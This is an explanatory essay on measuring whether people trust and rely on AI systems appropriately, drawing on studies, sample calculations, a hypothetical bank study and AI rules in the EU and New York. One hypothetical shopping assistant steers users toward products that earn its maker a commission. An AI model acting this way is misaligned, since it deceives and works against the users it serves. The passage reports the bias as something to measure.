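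To see how common this problem is, Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Seven covered only perceptions or matters of taste, such as music recommendations. The other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Could participants have worked out the best choice? | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, but only in some conditions | 3 |
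| No | 25 |
| The paper gives too little detail to tell | 4 |

So at most 14 of the 39 studies gave participants a fair chance, and only 10 (26%) clearly did. Only seven consistently scored participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Participants in the other studies may well have relied on AI too much, but those studies couldn't show it. The sample is several years old, so study methods may have improved since.

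### Where the two sides disagree

Benk and Sokol agree that many studies leave the decision problem underspecified, and cite Hullman and colleagues on this point. Neither side thinks a bad outcome proves a bad decision, so both allow that the hiker might have chosen well and been unlucky. Benk and Sokol concede, though, that most people would find it absurd to call her choice successful after a head injury. They also accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

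Hullman and colleagues also concede that if people in a randomised experiment make more accurate decisions with an AI than without one, researchers can conclude that the AI helped, even if the problem was underspecified. They accept that researchers can study what people value without judging their choices, then use what they learn to set the payoffs in a later experiment. They also allow researchers to adopt a different standard of good decisions, provided they justify it as rigorously. Finally, they say that their framework no longer applies to an experiment that draws out people's intrinsic values, such as wanting to feel like a good citizen by voting.

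Researchers disagree about what they may say when the options and goals are in question. Hullman and colleagues would have them only describe what people do. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the most interesting decisions. They would judge the decision process by asking how well a person's framing of the decision reflected her goals and whether her strategy suited the situation.

Benk and Sokol are right that the framing can be the hardest part of a decision. But their paper offers an argument without data or a method for scoring a decision process. Two researchers could watch the same hiker, disagree about whether she framed her choice well, and have no way to settle it. Until such a method exists, Hullman and colleagues' limit seems right for claims about how much a person should have relied on an AI.

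Researchers can still identify false beliefs about a system and some bad choices without knowing exactly what a person wants. If one pension fund has higher expected returns, lower risk and lower fees than another, an investor who cares only about these things shouldn't accept advice to buy the second, however she weighs them. This test identifies only the clearest errors, and it can't show whether Ben chose badly, because each of his funds is better in one respect.

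### Trust in honesty, purpose and values

Accuracy is also the wrong benchmark when people trust a system to be honest or to act in their interests. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most definitions of appropriate trust focus on what a system can do. In 38% of the papers they reviewed, appropriate trust meant a match between a system's perceived and actual ability. They recommend studying integrity and benevolence as well, but ask what integrity would mean for a machine and how anyone could measure it.

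Questionnaires already include items about these qualities. Participants in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) rated statements such as "This AI assistant is honest" and "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind" for an assistant that explained Reddit posts. Their ratings show how they saw the assistant, but it is hard to say what the right ratings would have been.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no goodwill towards us and no motivation to act in our interests, so people can rely on them but can't appropriately trust them the way they trust a doctor. If that is right, anyone who agrees that an assistant has their best interests in mind is mistaken, however useful the assistant is. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) attributes integrity to the people who design, deploy and govern AI. On that view, Dana's suspicion that the bank tuned its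 lending system to increase volume is a belief about the bank's managers, which researchers should check against what those managers did. The paper also asks whose values an AI should conform to, which can't be settled with accuracy data.

Some parts of honesty and purpose do have a factual benchmark. Suppose a shopping assistant chooses between pairs of equally good products, and one product in each pair earns the assistant's maker a commission. An impartial assistant would pick the commissioned product about 50 times in 100, but this one picks it 70 times. A user who expects 50 has overestimated its impartiality, with an error of 20 percentage points. This doesn't settle whether she should stop using it, because she may not mind the bias if the assistant is free and the products are equally good.

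Ratings of benevolence can also change for reasons unrelated to a system's purpose. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which people thought a more human-like system was more benevolent, although this didn't affect how much trust they showed in their behaviour. If trust rises only because a system seems more human, the increase is unwarranted, since the system's purpose hasn't changed.

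For some people, moral qualities are central to what trust means. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) asked African respondents to describe trust in their own words. Some linked it to freedom from errors, but more linked it to moral truthfulness, such as a relationship with "someone or something that can't lie". The question didn't mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking only of other people. Still, a researcher who compared these respondents' trust with a system's accuracy could be measuring something other than what they meant by trust.

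### When the user cannot check the answer

Sometimes there is a right answer, but the person receiving the advice cannot find it. Patients and legal clients are often in this position, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. The adviser later caught the error in a rule book, asked an AI to check the schedule, or received an automatic correction from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check it independently.

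Participants trusted advisers less after seeing them make a mistake. Without AI, the average trust rating was 85 out of 100 for advisers who made no error and 64 for those who made one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the averages were 83 and 67. Participants didn't trust the AI significantly more when it caught errors, and the drop in trust in the adviser didn't depend significantly on how the AI was involved.

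Participants had good reason to rate advisers who made errors lower on expertise. Suppose half of advisers are good and miss 5% of invalid courses, while the other half are poor and miss 30%. After one miss, the chance that an adviser is poor rises from 50% to 86%. But participants also rated these advisers lower on integrity and benevolence, and overlooking a course rule is weak evidence about either. People who can't check advice may be using one visible mistake to judge the adviser's character as well as their expertise.

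The experiment can't show whether trust in the AI was calibrated, because the AI was never wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that participants saw little evidence of how good the AI was. Their trust might have changed if they had seen it fail or explain its corrections.

Epistemic dependence also means that miscalibrated trust doesn't always reflect a bad decision. Suppose an AI gets 95% of schedules right, but a student who has seen only one of its schedules expects it to get 70% right. She under-trusts the AI by 25 percentage points, but by Hullman and colleagues' standard this doesn't show that she reasoned badly, because nobody gave her the information she needed.

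### Substitutes for a right answer

Researchers who don't know the right answer could wait to see what happens. This works best when everyone agrees on what counts as success and the only problem is that it takes time to show. But a single outcome is weak evidence, and even ten can mislead. Suppose one way of using an AI succeeds 90% of the time and another 80% of the time. If researchers observe ten decisions made each way, the worse method will do at least as well as the better one about 38% of the time. Waiting also can't settle a dispute about goals. Ten years of returns would show how much money Ben made, but not whether the extra growth was worth the worry.

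A panel of experts can judge advice sooner. Suppose a chatbot advises a tenant to settle a dispute, and three of five lawyers agree with the advice. If the tenant expected 90% of lawyers to agree, she overestimated the panel's support by 30 points. That is a real calibration error, but it is about lawyers' opinions, and the two who disagreed may be right. With only five lawyers, one change of mind would also move the result by 20 points.

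Larger panels help only if their members make different mistakes. If three lawyers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three learned the same outdated rule, they will all make the same mistake. Lawyers can tell the tenant her chances in court, but they have no special authority on how much she should value staying on good terms with her landlord.

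Another approach is to ask whether a person checked the advice as carefully as the stakes required, which researchers can judge without knowing whether the advice was right. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the tenant $100, and a check costs $1 and catches half of all errors. If the chance of an error is 2%, checking saves her $1 on average (0.02 × 0.5 × $100), which is exactly what it costs, so the check is worth making whenever the chance is higher. A tenant who has no good reason to be at least 98% sure of the answer should check it. If she doesn't, a researcher can criticise her even if the answer turns out to be correct.

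Even careful checking doesn't show that a person's final level of trust is right, since they might find nothing wrong and become too confident. It is also unfair to expect checks from people who can't make useful ones, like the students in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The woman who asked the chatbot about moving closer to her parents can check what it told her about rents and train times, but no check can establish that moving is the right choice for her.

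Finally, researchers could ask people months later whether they still endorse their decision. This judges the decision by their own values, and it can reveal regrets that a test of accuracy would miss. But knowing how a decision turned out affects whether people still endorse it, so the injured hiker may condemn a choice that was sensible at the time. Asking people before they learn the outcome would remove this problem, though the outcomes of many decisions emerge gradually.

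Whether people endorse a choice later is least informative when the AI has changed what they want. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people like Ben to a chatbot that argues for the growth fund or one that argues for the steady fund. If each chatbot persuades most of its users, and 90% of both groups endorse their choice a year later, endorsement can't show which fund suited them better. A developer who used endorsement to measure how good the advice was would reward the chatbot for being persuasive.

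## What would measurement guidelines have to require?

Published guidelines for studying trust in AI would help researchers measure trust more carefully, but they include little about how much each participant should have trusted the system. A researcher could follow all of them and still not know which participants trusted it too much.

### The existing guidelines

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers that reported experiments on trust in AI and proposes 16 guidelines. Most of the guidelines address something those papers neglected.

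| Guideline | What the reviewed papers did |
| --- | --- |
| Define trust | 22 papers gave a definition, and they used 11 different ones |
| Give participants something to lose | 12 studies put nothing at stake, and 20 used real consequences, such as money or waiting time |
| Ask how confident participants are in their own ability | 10 papers did |
| Let people use the system for a long time | Participants used it for about 35 minutes on average |
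| Use established questionnaires | 19 papers altered one without testing the new version |

Other guidelines recommend that researchers record participants' expertise, prefer measures that account for the system's precision, and call behaviour "trust-related" rather than "trust".

Wischnewski and colleagues end their survey with five recommendations. Researchers should aim for calibrated trust instead of more trust, recruit experts if the task needs them, and combine validated questionnaires with measures of behaviour. They should plan when and how to correct people's trust, and note whether people work alongside the system or hand the task to it. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, can't accept or reject each turn of the wheel, so almost the only evidence of reliance a researcher can observe is when the passenger takes over.

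The two lists agree on much of this, but they conflict mainly over what participants should expect at the start. Vereschak and colleagues want researchers to control these expectations, because trust won't form unless people expect something good. Some studies did this by making the first recommendations error-free. But if a system is right 80% of the time, removing all the errors from the first ten cases causes some of the over-trust that the researcher then measures. Vereschak and colleagues see this danger and advise against such priming in studies that evaluate a system.

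A study of calibration should also report exactly what participants were told about the system's accuracy. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying combatants, in which people who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't.

Neither list includes a separate target for each participant, or the facts needed to calculate one. Vereschak and colleagues want to know about expertise and self-confidence because these help explain why trust varies. Wischnewski and colleagues want researchers to find ways to identify users who currently over-trust or under-trust.

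It is hard to tell whether researchers follow the guidelines, since the evidence is indirect. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed date from 2023 to 2025. They averaged 309 participants, compared with 134 in the older papers, which fits the advice to recruit more. Nearly all asked for an answer before showing the AI's advice, while only 14 of the 65 older quantitative studies did. But most relied on lay participants, 45% set tasks that didn't match participants' expertise, and few followed reliance over time. The two reviews also selected different kinds of study, so the differences may have little to do with the guidelines.

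### Setting a target for each person

Before collecting data, researchers should write down what will count as too much or too little trust, and for whom. Wischnewski and colleagues recommend settling this in advance, for instance with a pre-test. A researcher who decides afterward can choose among several accuracy figures and will often find one that makes participants look calibrated.

To set a target for reliance, researchers need to measure each person's skill without the AI, how harmful a mistake would be, and how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. Asking people how skilled they are isn't enough, because people tend to be overconfident. A test is better, but a short one is imprecise. If Dana gets 14 of 20 questions right on her own, her score is 70% with a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly how far such a score typically falls from the true value. She might well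 be as good as an AI that is right 80% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 84 questions.

Participants must also have something to lose, and the amount must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a crowd-worker earns a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer, and a one-minute check always reveals whether the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check earns her 2 cents on average, or $1.20 an hour. She would be wise to accept every answer, and a researcher who recorded this as over-reliance would be mistaking a sensible response to low pay for misplaced trust. With a bonus of $1, checking earns $12 an hour. But Vereschak and colleagues warn that very large bonuses can also harm motivation, by putting people under pressure.

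Imaginary stakes are cheaper but may not work. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the emergency's credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

### Changing the system and watching people respond

If a study tests only one system at one level of accuracy, high trust in it could come from the system's quality or from the participants' general faith in machines. Tim Miller, one of Jacovi's co-authors, has argued that research on explanations often overlooks whether people should trust the model at all. If the model is poor, their trust ought to fall. Wischnewski and colleagues similarly left studies out of their survey if they only compared trust with and without an explanation. Only two medical papers remained, partly because many health care researchers had simply tried to raise trust.

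Researchers should vary how trustworthy the system is while keeping its appearance the same, and randomise the order in which participants see the versions. In one study in the survey, people whose aid fell from perfect to 80% reliability judged it less reliable than did people whose aid had been at 80% all along. If a study always showed the better version first, the worse one would look less trusted than it would be on its own.

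Guidelines would have to require measuring belief and reliance separately, because time pressure or a rule at work can change one without the other. They would also have to require repeated measurements. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues examined, 22 used them only at the end, when a recent mistake can distort the answers. Asking after every case is tiring, so asking after every 20 or so is a reasonable compromise.

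The participants should be the people who will use the system. The right level of trust for a novice is wrong for an expert, and their attitudes may also differ. One study in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey found experts less willing than lay users to rely on automation. If a committee will make the decision, researchers should test committees, but 81 of the 83 papers in the older review studied only individuals.

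The last requirement, and the hardest to meet, is that researchers report over-trust and under-trust for each person, because opposite errors cancel out in an average.

### The precision of one person's score

Only an AI's wrong outputs can reveal over-reliance, and a good AI produces few of them. In 30 trials with an AI that is right 80% of the time, about 6 outputs are wrong. If Dana accepts 3 of the 6, her over-reliance rate is 50%, with a standard error of

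√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%, so the test has shown almost nothing about her.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong outputs in 30 trials | Trials for 6 wrong outputs (standard error 20 points) | Trials for 25 wrong outputs (standard error 10 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 6 | 30 | 125 |
| 90% | 3 | 60 | 250 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 300 | 1,250 |

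At four minutes per loan application, 300 trials take 20 hours and 1,250 take 83 hours. If the AI is right 98% of the time, there is a 55% chance that 30 trials will include no wrong outputs.

Comparing people is even harder. Suppose Dana and Ben both accept half of all wrong outputs in the long run. If each sees 6 wrong outputs, their scores will differ by at least 33 percentage points about 39% of the time. A bank that gave extra training to the higher scorer would often be acting on a difference due to chance.

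Under-reliance is easier to measure because most outputs are correct. If Dana rejects 6 of the 24 correct outputs, her under-reliance rate is 25%, with a standard error of 9 points. How often she checks is also easier to measure, since she can check every output. If she checks half of 30 outputs, the standard error is again 9 points. A short study can therefore measure how often a person checks more precisely than how often she misses mistakes.

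### Adding errors, or borrowing from the group

Researchers can get more wrong outputs by planting them, as Swaroop and colleagues did with their probes. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time, and a researcher adds 24 files with planted errors to 300 ordinary ones. The officers see about 30 wrong outputs instead of 6, which cuts the standard error from 20 points to 9 but lowers the accuracy they see to 91%.

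If the AI is less accurate in a test than at work, the right amount of checking can differ too. In the earlier loan-file example, a check costs $10 and an uncaught error costs $300, so officers should check every file if the AI is 91% accurate and none if it is 98% accurate. If those were its accuracy rates in the test and at work, an officer who behaved perfectly would check every file in the test and none at work, and her test score would be a poor guide to her ordinary behaviour.

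The first planted error largely avoids this problem, because until then the officer has used only the real system. If 200 officers each see one planted error, the researcher can estimate the group's rate with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, but has only a single yes or no for each officer.

Planted errors also need to resemble real ones. A 2026 study by Liu and colleagues tested AI systems that check legal citations, using briefs with planted errors. The systems reliably caught citations to nonexistent cases, but not wrong page references or misstatements of what a case said. If people have similar difficulties, a researcher could make them look careful or careless by choosing which errors to plant.

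The other remedy is a multilevel model, which estimates everyone's rate together and pulls each person's score towards the group average. In a simple version,

estimate = group average + w × (own score − group average),

where w is the variance of true rates between people, divided by that variance plus the variance from measurement error. Suppose true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and each score has a standard error of 20. Then w = 225 / (225 + 400) = 0.36. If the group average is 50% and Ben accepted all 6 wrong outputs, his estimate is 50 + 0.36 × 50 = 68%.

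On average, such estimates are closer to the truth than the raw scores, so they suit research on how much people differ, but they are less suited to judging individuals. With the same w, Ben's estimate would be 55% in a group that averaged 30% and 81% in a group that averaged 70%, even though he behaved the same way. A model can pull his estimate towards the average for people with similar skills instead of the whole group's, but it would still depend on other people's behaviour. With 100 wrong outputs per person, w rises to 0.9 and the problem nearly disappears.

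### A model study

Suppose the bank buys an AI assistant that answers loan officers' questions about its lending rules. It wants to know whether 60 of its officers rely on the assistant appropriately.

To create the benchmark, the study first has two members of the compliance department independently write reference answers to several hundred past questions, before seeing the assistant's answers. They drop any question on which they disagree, so the study covers only settled rules. An answer counts as wrong if it leaves out a condition that would change the officer's decision. By this standard, the assistant is right on 95% of questions about proof of income and 75% of questions about foreign income.

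Next, the officers answer 40 questions without the assistant. Assume none of them does as well as the assistant on either topic, so they have to choose between accepting its answer and checking it in the rule book. They then check 20 selected answers, knowing that 10 are wrong, while the researchers time them and count the errors they find.

The bank estimates that a wrong answer costs it $80 and that an officer's time costs $30 an hour. It can then set a target for each officer with the rule used for the two tenants, which compares the loss a check prevents with the cost of the check.

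| | Chloe | Ben | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time and cost of a check | 4 minutes, $2 | 10 minutes, $5 | 20 minutes, $10 |
| Errors found | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Checking pays if the chance of an error is above | 2.8% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Proof of income (5% wrong) | Check | Accept | Accept |
| Foreign income (25% wrong) | Check | Check | Uncertain |

Ten errors are too few to measure anyone's checking precisely. This doesn't matter for Chloe and Ben, because their targets stay the same even if they really find only 56% of errors, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. Dana's interval runs from 12% to 74%, so it isn't clear whether she should check answers about foreign income herself. She should refer them to Ben if she can, because his check saves $18 on average and costs $5, a better return than hers even if she finds 74% of errors.

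In the main part of the study, each officer answers 80 questions with the current assistant and 80 with an older version that looks identical. The older version is right on 85% of questions about proof of income and 55% of questions about foreign income. Half the officers start with the older version. All of them see the assistant's answer immediately, as they would at work, and the researchers record whether they accept it, check it or replace it. After every 20 questions, the officers estimate how many of the next 100 answers on each topic will be right. They also fill in a trust questionnaire at the beginning and the end, which could reveal suspicions that the accuracy estimates would miss.

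The officers take part during paid hours, so they lose nothing by checking for a long time unless the researchers penalize it. The researchers therefore deduct 80 points for each wrong final answer and half a point for each minute of checking, in proportion to the bank's own costs. Each point is worth one cent of the officers' bonus.

Across both versions, each officer sees about 36 wrong answers, which gives a standard error of about 8 points for an over-reliance rate of 50%. At five minutes per question, this part takes each officer 13 hours. For 60 officers, that is 800 hours, or $24,000 of the bank's time. A cheaper study could still measure the group well, but it would reveal less about each officer.

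Suppose these are some of the results for the current version.

| | Chloe | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign-income answers expected to be right, out of 100 | 75 | 95 |
| Proof-of-income answers checked, out of 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Foreign-income answers checked, out of 40 | 40 | 10 |

Ben believed that 95% of the assistant's answers on foreign income were right, which was 20 points too high. By his target, he should have checked all 40 answers, and the 30 he skipped cost the bank an average of $13 each, or $390 in total. Skipping them would have made sense if his estimate had been correct. The bank should show him the assistant's actual accuracy on foreign income.

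Chloe also falls short of her target. She skipped 34 checks on proof of income that would each have saved $1.60, a loss of only $54. If she also knows that these answers are right 95% of the time, telling her so won't help, and the bank should ask why she skips the checks. The bank can also test Ben with the older version, because he should check its answers about proof of income as well. If he goes on accepting them, he has failed to notice the difference or to act on it.

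The published report should include each officer's target, belief errors and reliance, with confidence intervals. It should also include the assistant's version and its accuracy on each topic. Anyone who thinks an error costs $800 instead of $80 could then recalculate the targets.

### What the law asks of users

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act,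 such as credit assessment, and the later one for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, because Ben could pass a quiz about it and still expect 95% of the foreign-income answers to be right. To test whether a warning works, a regulator would have to compare officers who see it with officers who don't, and measure what they believe and what they check. The regulator should also count the correct answers that officers reject. Otherwise a provider could appear to reduce automation bias with a warning that made officers reject good and bad advice alike.

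Lawyers in New York face more specific duties. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the rules and guidance that apply in the state's courts. Under a model rule that judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, people who use AI for a court filing must understand the tool's capabilities and limitations, review the filing carefully, and make sure it contains no invented cases or other fabricated material. Guidance issued by the American Bar Association in 2024 lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

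These duties concern what lawyers do, and Williams notes that the documents imposing them don't mention trust. In effect, the duties require lawyers to rely on AI appropriately. To do that, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at her task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to notice them. Williams argues that nobody has collected this evidence. A 2025 study of commercial legal research tools found that they gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, but it covered only a few products, which may have changed since, and didn't measure how easily lawyers could spot the errors.

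Courts and bar associations have mostly responded by prescribing procedures, such as training, checklists and human review. One law firm's written policy required lawyers to independently verify an AI tool's output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with fabricated material. Review is especially weak at catching omissions. A lawyer can look up a citation, but she can find out that the tool missed the leading case only by repeating the research.

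Williams proposes a shared system for evaluating legal AI and lists 15 requirements for it. The system would report failure rates for each task, measure how a tool's errors differ from human ones, and repeat the tests when the tool or the law changes. Lawyers could also run the tests on their own confidential documents. Because all of this concerns the tools, the system would supply the benchmark for a study like the bank's but would not show how well any lawyer meets it.

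### Why one standard for everyone would fail

A professional body might prefer a simpler rule, such as one that lets users accept no more than 20% of an AI's wrong outputs. But this would penalise some people for sensible behaviour. Dana's best policy with the lending system, for example, was to accept every recommendation, which gave her an over-reliance rate of 100%. She could meet the standard by rejecting every recommendation, but she would then make more mistakes.

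The standard would also misclassify some people by chance. Suppose each person's test contains 6 wrong outputs, so accepting 2 or more means failing. Someone whose true rate of accepting wrong outputs is 10% would fail 11% of the time, while someone whose true rate is 40% would pass 23% of the time. A longer test would reduce these errors, but it would still be unfair to people whose right level of reliance is different.

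Williams argues that the acceptable error rate also depends on the task. A rate of invented citations that is tolerable in an exploratory memo may be unacceptable in a court brief. His system would therefore let users set their own thresholds and would report results against them.

Everyone can still measure things in the same way, because people can use the same report to reach different decisions. Suppose researchers report that a tool gets 5% of citations wrong, and that lawyers find 60% of these errors with a three-minute check. If the check costs a lawyer $10 and a wrong citation in a memo would cost her $100, checking saves $3 on average, which is less than it costs. If a wrong citation in a filed brief would cost $5,000, checking saves $150 on average and is worth it. Both decisions depend on the same three measurements, and the lawyer has to supply only the stakes.

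A regulator could therefore require everyone to report the same measures without setting one target level of trust for everyone. Providers would publish how often each version fails at each task, how often the intended users notice the failures, and how long a check takes them. Employers who test their staff would publish how many people over-trust the AI and how many under-trust it, by how much, and against what benchmark. They would have to define each figure carefully. Williams points out that when reviewers accept most outputs at the first attempt, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient.

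A common minimum is still reasonable where mistakes harm other people. New York's model rule, for example, doesn't let lawyers expose judges to more invented cases just because they are comfortable with more risk. The state's court system has gone further for its own judges and staff, declaring general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research. Such a minimum limits what people may do with a tool, but the right amount of checking above it can still vary.

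Guidelines for common reporting would also have to specify who does the testing. One guide for legal aid providers in New York calls for each to establish its own error rates, though they have little money or technical expertise to do so. People who represent themselves in court have even less, yet under the model rule they have the same duty of review as lawyers. If each provider or litigant tested a tool on a few dozen questions, the results would be imprecise and hard to compare. AI providers and researchers can run much larger tests once and share the results, so a reporting duty should fall on them first.
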